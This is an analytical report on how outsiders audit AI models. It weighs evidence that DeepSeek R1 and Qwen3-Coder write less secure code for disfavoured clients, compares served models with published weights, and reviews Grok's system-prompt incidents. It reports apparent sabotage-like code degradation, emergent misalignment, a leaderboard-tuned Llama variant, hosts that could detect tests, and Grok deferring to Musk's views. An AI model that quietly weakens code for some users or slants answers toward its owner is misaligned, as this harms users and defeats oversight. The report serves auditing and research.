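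In the Washington Post's September figures, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, 22.8% of answers to requests for industrial control software contained flaws, compared with 42.1% when the Islamic State would be running the system. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* presented 22.8% as the rate for standard responses, which makes it look like an earlier version of the 19%. It is more likely the rate for an industrial control system with no place named, since 22.8% of 250 is exactly 57.

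If so, it is the right figure to compare with the one for Tibet, because only the place differs. The words "industrial control system" would then account for nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2%.

| Comparison | Vulnerable responses | z |
|---|---|---|
| No client, against a control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 2.2 |
| A control system with no place named, against one in Tibet | 22.8% and 27.2% | 1.1 |
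| A control system with no group named, against one run by Islamic State | 22.8% and 42.1% | 3.6 to 4.6 |

A z of 1.1 could easily arise by chance. The last row gives a range because R1 refused 61% of the Islamic State requests, and CrowdStrike may have scored only the rest. At either end of that range, the Islamic State comparison is the only published one that remains significant after correction for 120 tests. Western models also refuse to help the Islamic State, so the best-supported effect in the study is not specific to Chinese politics.

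CrowdStrike tested several Western models but published their vulnerability rates only for the plain prompt. Their rates for the politically sensitive prompts would help show how their code changed.

### A failed replication

Researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the effect and described the attempt on the forum LessWrong in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They tested R1 on 20 tasks under each of two prominent CrowdStrike triggers and a control, running every task five times. An AI judge scored the results on the same scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference.

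A test of that size could easily miss the effect. With 100 responses per group, a real difference between 19% and 27.2% would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about 28% of the time. Detection was even harder in the replication because the judge rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. If a trigger raised the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's example, the rate would rise only from 85% to 90%, and the test would detect that less than a fifth of the time.

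The researchers were unsure why the rate was so high. They suggested the tasks might be too hard or the judge's instructions might be poor, and said they lacked a background in security. A reader who looked through the responses concluded that R1 really was writing insecure code most of the time.

The researchers also asked the judge a yes-or-no question about one specific flaw in each task, and they checked whether R1 became worse at programming in general. R1 solved the problems normally even when the prompt was openly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. It began to refuse only when they described the client as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

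The third check, the most informative, used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests made by Meta and CrowdStrike. The researchers looked for flaws with static analysis, in which software searches code for known faults without running it, and again found no noticeable difference. In a test of this size, an effect as large as CrowdStrike's example would be statistically significant at the 5% level about 64% of the time, if static analysis picks up the same kinds of flaw.

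These results should lower confidence in a large, general effect, but they don't rule out a small one or one limited to certain tasks. The researchers noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details needed for a replication. They could test the same model because R1's weights are public, but their tasks and judge may have differed from CrowdStrike's.

### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to the US government, tested five newer models in May 2026. Four were Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5), and the fifth was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main finding of its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), is that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when testers stated in the prompt that the code was for a US government agency. MiniMax's and DeepSeek's scores rose by 20% or less,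 Kimi's did not change and Claude's fell by 18%.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 test runs (the main report gives "more than 2,800"), but the company scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and 27 descriptions of the client. Booz Allen publishes no significance tests or margins of error, so readers can't tell how much of the 130% could be due to chance.

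The company attributes the missing scores to refusals. But even on tasks chosen to provoke refusals, average refusal rates ranged from 2% for Claude to 80% for MiniMax, which is too low overall to explain why 70% of all runs went unscored. Whatever their cause, the missing scores could distort the comparison. If a model refuses harder or more sensitive requests from one client but accepts them from another, the programs that do get scored are no longer comparable between the two clients.

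Booz Allen's evidence on refusals is better designed. The company paired requests that differed only in the country named, such as software to detect Chinese hackers and software to detect Russian ones. The Chinese models accepted the requests about Russia but refused some of those about China, so they were not simply avoiding security work or work for the US government. The appendix says the models refused the requests about China "in all cases", but its chart puts DeepSeek's refusal rate at 8%.

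Booz Allen recorded a model's reasoning when it was visible. In one case, MiniMax quoted a rule against military work, debated whether to refuse, and then wrote the code anyway, with more faults than usual. Booz Allen presents such cases as evidence that models cite a rule and then quietly degrade the code. But the distraction of considering a refusal could have caused the faults as easily as any aim to do poor work.

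Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it recommends barring Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure use. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Booz Allen has a commercial stake because it sells AI evaluation and government technology services. The article also points out that Kimi's overall vulnerability score was lower than Claude's, so Booz Allen's results do not support treating all Chinese models as less secure.

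### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

In October 2026, Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, measured security more directly. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the client. Users of the service would sign up, log in and store a secret. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each finished program and attacks it. Hirundo counted a program as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded, so the measure did not rely on an AI judge's opinion of the code.

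Programs for a US defence contractor were exploitable 70% of the time, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. With 190 programs for each, z is again about 2.2. The gap remained when Hirundo told the model to write secure code in a further 210 runs, with 74% of programs exploitable for the US contractor and 59% for a neutral client. Hirundo also found that nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

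Hirundo's tests indicate that none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance, but the company had many comparisons to choose from. Each of the three headline gaps uses a different pairing of client, comparison group and type of flaw. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the company also picked this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. If the trial's results were separate from the main experiment, the gap on this task may be real, but it would still exaggerate the effect on ordinary programming.

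After Hirundo retrained the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the three gaps were no longer statistically significant. Luria says this work "proves the vulnerability is in the weights" and that neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen could show where the behaviour was located. But CrowdStrike had also run downloaded weights without a host's filters.

Evidence that the political alignment caused the insecure code would be more valuable, but the retraining provides little of it. A gap can be statistically significant in one model and not in another even when the two models barely differ, so Hirundo would need to test whether the gap itself changed. One gap between the US contractor and a neutral client also remained significant after retraining, which Hirundo interpreted as a response to the type of organisation rather than the country.

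Hirundo sells the kind of work that produced the retrained model. In *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, Uren (2026) accepted that the difference was statistically significant but pointed out that more than half of the programs failed even for the favoured client. Anyone using the model's code would therefore need other checks, whoever the client was.

Booz Allen and Hirundo both report that Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for American government or defence clients, so the claim about Qwen is somewhat better supported than the one about R1. Hirundo's work is only partly independent, because Hirundo knew Booz Allen's result and reused one of its neutral clients, a football fan club. Unlike Qwen3-Coder, R1 wrote its most secure code for the United States in CrowdStrike's September results, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*. This difference is not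 what we would expect from a single policy of harming American users, though different models may behave differently.

### Sabotage, side effect or noise

Some people in Washington read CrowdStrike's study as evidence of hostile intent. Congressman Darin LaHood said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security", as Uren reported. FDD (2025), a think tank, linked the findings to a growing threat of cyber espionage. CrowdStrike itself considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and Hirundo says its own study cannot determine whether the gap was deliberate.

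The pattern also fits sabotage poorly. To exploit the flaws, an attacker would need to know which ones a victim had received, and R1 wrote flawed code for clients of every kind. The effect's small size and irregularity don't rule sabotage out, because they would make it harder to discover. But none of the three companies has produced an instruction, a training example or a passage of reasoning that suggests sabotage.

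CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. In a well-known demonstration, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave harmful answers on other subjects. CrowdStrike suggests that something close to the reverse happened with R1. Training it to follow the party's line may have taught it to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with bad things, so that when those words appear in a system prompt, the model may behave badly in general, including when it writes code.

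This would explain why Islamic State had the highest published rate of flaws, since the model would have learned to associate that group with bad things too. CrowdStrike also found that a Llama model distilled from R1 often showed even more extreme biases. If that finding is right, the Llama model could have learned the association from R1's answers, as it could have learned the censorship. But CrowdStrike gives no figures for the distilled model, and nobody has yet shown that political training alone produces insecure code.

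Less secure code could also arise without political tuning. Experts told the Washington Post that the training data might contain lower-quality code from places such as Tibet, which a model would imitate when someone mentions Tibet. Some Slashdot readers suggested that any irrelevant detail about the client might distract the model. Both mechanisms could affect American models.

The gap reported for R1 may well be noise, because the only published rate for a client that Beijing specifically disfavours loses statistical significance after correction, and the replication found no gap. For Qwen3-Coder, a gap on some tasks is more likely than not, but its size is uncertain and its cause unknown.

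The public weights make several of these explanations testable:

- **Noise:** An independent team could choose one trigger in advance and collect enough responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 19% and 27.2%, it would need about 410 per group. For the smaller difference between 22.8% and 27.2%, it would need about 1,500. Running real attacks on the programs, as Hirundo did, would avoid the problems of an AI judge.
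- **Distraction or uneven training data:** The team could add equally unusual but harmless clients, and give the same prompts to Meta's original Llama and to the version distilled from R1. If only the distilled version wrote worse code for Tibet, the cause would lie in what DeepSeek added.
- **A side effect of political training:** Researchers could train a clean model on censored political answers that contain no code. If it then wrote less secure code for the same clients, sabotage would no longer be needed to explain the effect.

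That last experiment would show only what could have happened in DeepSeek's or Alibaba's training. As with the censorship, establishing what did happen would take the companies' post-training data or internal instructions. Willison (2025) made the same point about the Qwen 3 models months before CrowdStrike's results, arguing that while the training data stays closed, nobody can conclusively rule out that an open-weight model adds backdoors to the code it writes.

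## Comparing the model that is served with the weights that were published

Anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can also use them to check a company's service. They can run their copy with known settings, send the same prompts to it and to the service, and compare the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the company is serving a different model, has altered the published one, or is running it differently. Rager and colleagues did this on a small scale when they traced the refusals on Perplexity's service to compression. Users of a closed model have no such copy, so when its answers seem to get worse, they can only compare them with older answers that someone kept.

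### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's rating, and developers advertise high ratings. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Willison quoted its announcement, which mentioned an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena".

The version people could download was a different one. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental model's answers were consistently longer, used more formatting and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena called the model "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement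 reproduced by Willison (2025).

LMArena then added the public version. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that a user found it in 32nd place on 11 April, behind many older models. The gap indicates how much voters liked the experimental version's style, but it is weak evidence of whether the public version was worse at, for example, programming.

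Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name but had not said that the result did not apply to the free download. LMArena later changed its policies.

Meta's reply shows that the company tuned the model for conversation on purpose, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. Anyone could see the unusual style without the weights, but the public release let LMArena repeat the contest with the model that Meta had published.

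Rerunning a test on the published weights cannot show how many versions a developer tried first, because the rejected versions never leave the company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best rating benefits from luck as well as quality. If 27 equally good variants differed only through chance in the voting, the highest rating would on average be about two standard errors too high (a standard error is the typical size of a chance variation).

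### How quantization changes a model

Hosts can save money by serving a compressed version of the published model. A common form of compression is quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, for example, weights of 0.27 and 0.34 both become 0.3. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an eight-bit number 256, and a four-bit number 16.

Each rounding error is small, but a model uses billions of weights to choose every word, so together the errors slightly change the probabilities of the possible next words. One different word can then change the rest of a long answer.

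Quantizing a model to eight bits often causes a loss in performance that is hard to measure. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with their eight-bit versions on four standard tests. Llama 3 70B fell from 78.2% to 77.8% on general knowledge, stayed at 35.6% on mathematics, and rose from 29.6% to 33.2% on hard science questions. The much smaller Llama 3 8B, however, fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on mathematics.

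Heavier compression can make a model much less accurate. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing advertised CompactifAI, a line of highly compressed open models that it said kept their original accuracy. Its version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 36.7% on a mathematics competition, while several other hosts' versions scored 93.3% (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

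Developers sometimes publish models at low precision themselves. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights at about four bits, so a host that serves it that way is serving the weights as published. An auditor therefore needs to know the precision the developer released as well as the precision the host declares.

### A test for two sets of answers

Comparing single answers doesn't work, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues switched that randomness off and tested two models on 100 prompts, but the hosts' answers still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. An auditor therefore has to compare two collections of answers.

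Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its squared form, it is:

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the reference copy, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the host, and E means the average over many pairs. The function *k*, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are. The formula adds the average similarity among the reference answers to the average similarity among the host's answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same source, the result differs from zero only by chance.

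Suppose the reference copy answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the host's model answers "yes" 60% of the time. The simplest kernel is the identity kernel, which scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 if they differ.

- Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two host answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- A reference answer and a host answer match with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

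The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

To judge whether a measured discrepancy could be due to chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, and calculates the discrepancy again. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how often chance alone produces a discrepancy as large as the original. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the original discrepancy is statistically significant.

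An auditor needs many more answers to detect a small difference than a large one. For an 80% chance of telling a rate of 80% from a rate of 60%, the auditor needs about 80 answers each from the served model and the published weights. Telling 80% from 78% takes about 6,500 from each.

The identity kernel is of little use for long answers, because two long answers are hardly ever identical. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this version typically detected quantization and similar changes about 77% of the time. It could also detect additional training on material unrelated to the prompts. After they briefly trained a Llama model on code, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages.

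In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights at both precisions that the researchers counted as faithful. Every service from Perplexity failed, and every one from Microsoft Azure and Together AI passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, but according to the paper, nobody shared the work with any of the hosts before publication. Others could repeat the tests, since the researchers released their code and a million model outputs, and an audit cost less than a dollar.

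Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and its answers to the same prompt varied less than the original's. But the test cannot show why a service differs, or whether it is worse. On programming tasks, the size of the discrepancy correlated only moderately with the gap in accuracy. Only two of the hosts had disclosed changes that could affect answers. Together AI said it quantized models, and Fireworks said it reused stored answers to similar prompts.

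### Why hosts of gpt-oss scored differently

Within days of gpt-oss-120b's release, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared the model's performance across hosts on the 30 questions of a 2025 mathematics competition. It ran the test 32 times on each host. In a typical run, the model got 28 questions right on six hosts, 25 on Amazon and 24 on Microsoft Azure.

A mistake caused Azure's low score. Microsoft's Lucas Pickup explained that an old version of vLLM, a program for running models, had ignored the setting for how much the model should reason, so every request ran at the medium level. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure's score had risen to match the leaders'. Amazon's had slipped to 24, and Willison had found no explanation for its shortfall.

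In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) began a more systematic comparison. It runs a reference copy of the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, and gives this copy and each host's service the same three tests: using software tools, answering hard academic questions, and finding information in long documents. A host's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the reference copy's.

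The company found several causes other than quantization. Some hosts of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, cut off answers before the model finished reasoning, and the strictest of them scored half the reference result or less on the academic questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b handled tool requests badly and scored 22% on that test, compared with 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy.

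Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 hosts by late October 2026. These six give an idea of the range:

| Host | Accuracy relative to the reference copy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | $0.35 |
| CoreWeave | 100% | $0.07 |
| Microsoft Azure | 97% | $0.35 |
| Groq | 90% | $0.32 |
| Together AI | 81% | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 78% | $0.21 |

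The cheapest host in the table matched the reference, and the two least accurate hosts charged more than several better ones. This pattern doesn't suggest that hosts were quietly degrading models to undercut their rivals, which would pair low accuracy with low prices. A host could still degrade a model and keep the savings.

The scores also go out of date. Together AI passed every test in 2024 but did poorly here with a different model, while Amazon went from failing several tests to matching the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the results as dated snapshots with margins of error, so Amazon's score of 104% does not necessarily mean that its version is better than the original.

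A separate study, *Token Arena* (2026), also found that hosts of this model differ. Across 19 services, scores on a programming test ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%, and the fastest service was twelve times as fast as the slowest.

### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, built its own check after users reported strange results from other companies' services. Its K2 Vendor Verifier focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model produces to have other software run a search or a program. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends a fixed set of prompts to a host's service and compares the model's tool calls with those on Moonshot's own service.

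Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares both the form of a model's tool calls and how often the model makes them. It reports that in November 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's service and 1,703 on Fireworks'. All the calls were correctly formed, so a check of their form alone would have missed the difference.

Moonshot AI later released a broader set of six checks, one of which uses long mathematical answers to expose damage from quantization. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes differences between hosts as widespread and traces many of the early complaints to wrong settings for how randomly the model chooses words.

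Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, and it judges them against its own service, which outsiders cannot inspect. A failure may also be partly the developer's fault. After an engineer used the verifier to investigate poor tool calling, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advised users to choose copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation in the format the model expects. A host that had faithfully used the older files could have failed the test.

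### Gemma 4 under the name of Llama 4 Maverick

None of these causes involved swapping one model for another. The clearest example of such a swap comes from *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), which tested 96 services in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts.

The method identifies a model by the one-word answers it tends to repeat. When asked to name a smell, most models answer "lavender", but a model that answers "petrichor" once tends to give that answer again. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer to 96 such questions. To identify the model behind a service, he calculated how likely each model was to give the service's answers, and chose the most likely one. With forty one-word answers, this identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

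Of the 96 services, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One that claimed to be Llama 4 Maverick instead matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st out of 94. Two of three replies to a question about the model's name also gave it as Gemma 4. The bills were further evidence, because hosts charge by the token, or word fragment, and models divide text differently. For three test messages, the service charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly as Gemma 4's hosts did, while other hosts of Maverick charged for 15, 40 and 21.

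The host replied that it was serving Meta's official eight-bit release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and by 20 October it no longer listed the service. This is strong evidence of a substitution, but not that it was deliberate, since someone could have connected the wrong model by mistake. The substitution also affected ordinary users, because OpenRouter appears to have sent four of ten test requests for Maverick to this service on the day of the audit.

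The other three mismatches are less clear. One looks like Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning switched off. Another is Mistral's own service for Mistral Small 3.2, whose answers were closest to those of a newer Mistral model in two of three runs. Mistral may have replaced the model, or a hidden prompt may have changed its answers. The third, labeled DeepSeek V4 Flash, remains unexplained.

The 92 matches do not rule out quantization, because a quantized model would probably still resemble its original more than any other model. A separate comparison between hosts of the same model flagged 18 of the 92 as different from the other hosts, in some cases probably because of their reasoning settings.

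Parikh did not run any weights himself, but openness helped him indirectly. Many hosts can offer the same open model, so one that behaves differently from the rest stands out. Buyers of closed models can sometimes compare a reseller with the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three unofficial resellers and found evidence that some of their services were not running the model they were sold as. But if the official service changes, buyers have no independent standard to compare it with.

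Hosts can also change a model between audits. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked some hosts about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to make such monitoring about 30 times cheaper by using only prompts for which a tiny change in the model greatly changes its answers.

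### False alarms

A host can fail a test without altering the model. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the chip, the software, and how many other requests the host is processing. If two words are almost equally likely, the small difference is enough to change which one the model outputs. In one experiment that Parikh cites, a Qwen model with random sampling turned off still gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

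*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing only the software that ran a model often moved its accuracy scores by several percentage points. These shifts are as large as many of the differences in score between hosts.

Hidden system prompts also cause errors, because they change a model's answers even when the host serves the advertised weights. Parikh cites a study in which the test designed by Gao and colleagues wrongly rejected 67% of models under these conditions.

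Auditors can reduce false alarms by also comparing separate runs of the reference copy with each other. With suitable prompts, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguished a four-bit version of a small Qwen model from the 16-bit original, but found no meaningful difference between two runs of the 16-bit version. The result depended on the model and the prompts, so an audit that works for one model may miss the same compression in another.

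### Hosts that recognise a test

All these checks depend on the host treating test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could compare incoming prompts with well-known test questions, send any matches to the genuine model, and use a cheaper one for everything else. Asking the model its name is even easier to defeat. When the researchers told models from other companies "You are LLaMA" in a system prompt, many gave that as their name.

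A host could also send only some of its traffic to the cheaper model. If the host in the yes-or-no example did this with a fifth of its requests, 76% of its answers would be "yes". The squared discrepancy would fall from 0.08 to 0.0032, and an auditor would need about 1,700 answers from each side instead of 80. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with eight-bit Llama models, the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed model.

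Parikh suggests keeping a changing set of questions secret, though he has not tested this against a host that tries to cheat. *DiFR* (2025) describes another option for auditors who have the weights. The auditor takes one answer per prompt from the host and about 100 from the reference copy, then checks whether the host's answers are spread across the reference copy's rankings as expected if the two models match. Because the auditor doesn't have to repeat a prompt to the host, the requests look more like ordinary use.

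Some hosts also report the probability that the model gave to each word. Auditors can compare these probabilities with those from the published weights. This is more sensitive than comparing text, but hosts can stop reporting the probabilities.

Stronger guarantees require the host's cooperation. Some chips have a sealed area that can certify which program and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that using it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%, but users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids special hardware by using cryptography to check a small share of requests, with an overhead of under 1%. Such checks can establish that a host ran a particular set of weights, but outsiders still need the published weights to study how that model behaves.

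## Grok and X: published prompts and code

A company that keeps a model's weights private can still publish its system prompt or the code around it, as two of Elon Musk's companies have done. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has released several versions of the code that chooses posts for its users. The AI company xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on X. Outsiders can sometimes learn from these releases what a company intended, as well as what its product did.

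### Labels and boosts in Twitter's 2023 code

Twitter released much of the code behind its "For You" timeline on 31 March 2023. In a post quoted in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), Musk promised that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the site would probably show people.

Readers soon noticed that the code labelled some authors as Democrats, Republicans or "power users", and that Musk had his own label, "author_is_elon". Sourcegraph's *Liveblog* (2023) recorded Musk's label the same day. According to Fortune (2023), Musk said he had not known about the labels and objected to dividing people by party. A Twitter engineer said the party labels were for collecting metrics.

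Metrics can still influence a timeline. Sol Messing, writing for CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that Twitter fed measurements of Musk's experience of the site into its experimentation platform, which it had historically used to decide whether to launch changes. If managers rejected changes that shrank Musk's audience, his posts would have benefited even if no code promoted them. The code can't show whether managers did this. Gregor Wiedemann later said in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that early versions directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts, but the labels alone don't support a claim that strong.

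A less famous but more solid discovery was that the code multiplied the scores of posts by subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid service, by four for viewers who followed the author and by two for everyone else. Arvind Narayanan pointed out for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter's page for the service advertised priority for subscribers' replies but did not mention a boost for their ordinary posts. This comes close to output manipulation, though in a feed rather than a chatbot, and outsiders found it because the code was public. Narayanan cautioned that doubling a score does not double a post's audience. Only Twitter could run the experiments needed to measure the real effect.

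The release left out the ranking models' weights, the training data and many of the live settings. Messing found some of the values assigned to different interactions in a companion repository, where a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. But Messing warned that these values could not explain the timeline without the missing parts.

### Grok's prompts before xAI published them

In February 2025, X users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to PolitiFact, the instruction kept Grok from naming Musk when people asked who spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

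The users found the instruction with only the ordinary chatbot, before xAI had published its prompts. It is still some of the most direct evidence of output manipulation in any of these cases, because it was in plain language and favoured the company's owner. The instruction shows what its writer wanted, but outsiders have to rely on xAI's account of who wrote it.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt in a way that "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". It then started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. Anyone reading Grok's replies could see that something was wrong, but outsiders could not use the repository to check xAI's account of the cause because it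 opened only after the incident.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

The repository had its first serious test within two months. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then removed the second instruction from the prompt for Grok 3, the model then in use. Readers of the repository could see both changes, which made the added line look like the cause.

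xAI gave a more complicated explanation. It said that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours, and that these made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The Decoder reported that the old instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, and that they also encouraged politically incorrect statements. If xAI is right, someone who read only the published prompt would have missed an important part of the cause.

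MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the company's prompt for Grok 4, the next model, again encouraged politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". The company evidently didn't regard the published line as the main problem.

Training may also have contributed. In June, Musk had asked X users to send "divisive facts" for training Grok. xAI said the July failure was independent of the underlying language model, but no outsider could test that without the weights. The published prompt, the outdated instructions and the training all pushed in a similar direction, so the public evidence can't show how much each contributed.

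### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Grok 4 displayed some of its steps while it worked. AiNews reported that soon after the model's launch in July 2025, users including the developer Jeremy Howard noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering political questions. For a question about American immigration policy, the display included "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". A question about the best type of mango prompted no such search.

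The published prompt was useful because it contained no instruction to consult Musk. For controversial subjects, it asked for sources representing all sides. According to The Decoder, Willison thought the most likely explanation was that Grok "knows" who developed it. xAI similarly said that when someone asked Grok for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company.

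That account makes an accident more likely than an order, but it comes from xAI. The lack of an instruction in the published prompts is also weak evidence, because the previous week's events had shown that xAI might have unpublished instructions.

xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt, which Willison (2025) found in the repository. It required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The line addressed the behaviour without removing whatever in the weights had produced it. In November 2025, Grok was insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ, as Uren noted. Users found this from the answers alone.

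### Running old prompts again

The New York Times used the published prompts to test Grok. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through xAI's API, with the system prompts that the company had used at different times. The Decoder reported that the Times concluded xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right.

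One question put to Grok was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, which encouraged politically incorrect answers, it took a position.

The reporters ran an experiment rather than just reading the prompts. If the model stays the same and only the prompt changes, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt. The reporters did not need Grok's weights, but they depended on xAI to keep a suitable model available and unchanged between tests. Their method also leaves out anything the chatbot on X receives from other software, including the outdated instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts.

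With public weights, outsiders would not have to depend on xAI, but the company had not released them for Grok 3 or Grok 4, the models involved in the 2025 incidents. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Grok-1 was pretrained but not post-trained for conversation, so outsiders could learn little from it about how xAI later tuned its chatbot.

### Grok inside X's recommendation code

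X also began using Grok to help moderate and rank posts. In September 2025 it added more than 65,000 lines to the 2023 repository, many of them for this purpose. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, audited the updated code by tracing each component of the finished timeline back to whatever supplied it, excluding code that the current product never reaches.

Outsiders could not trace the system past 13 points where working code depended on something X had not released. Anyone can read the rule that removes posts more than 48 hours old, because it is in the repository. But an external model predicts how each viewer will react to a post, and the 30 values that turn those predictions into a score are all set to zero in the public code. X supplies the real values when the system runs. The code also multiplies the score of a reply from someone the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75 twice,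 which reduces it to about 56%, but X can replace either factor.

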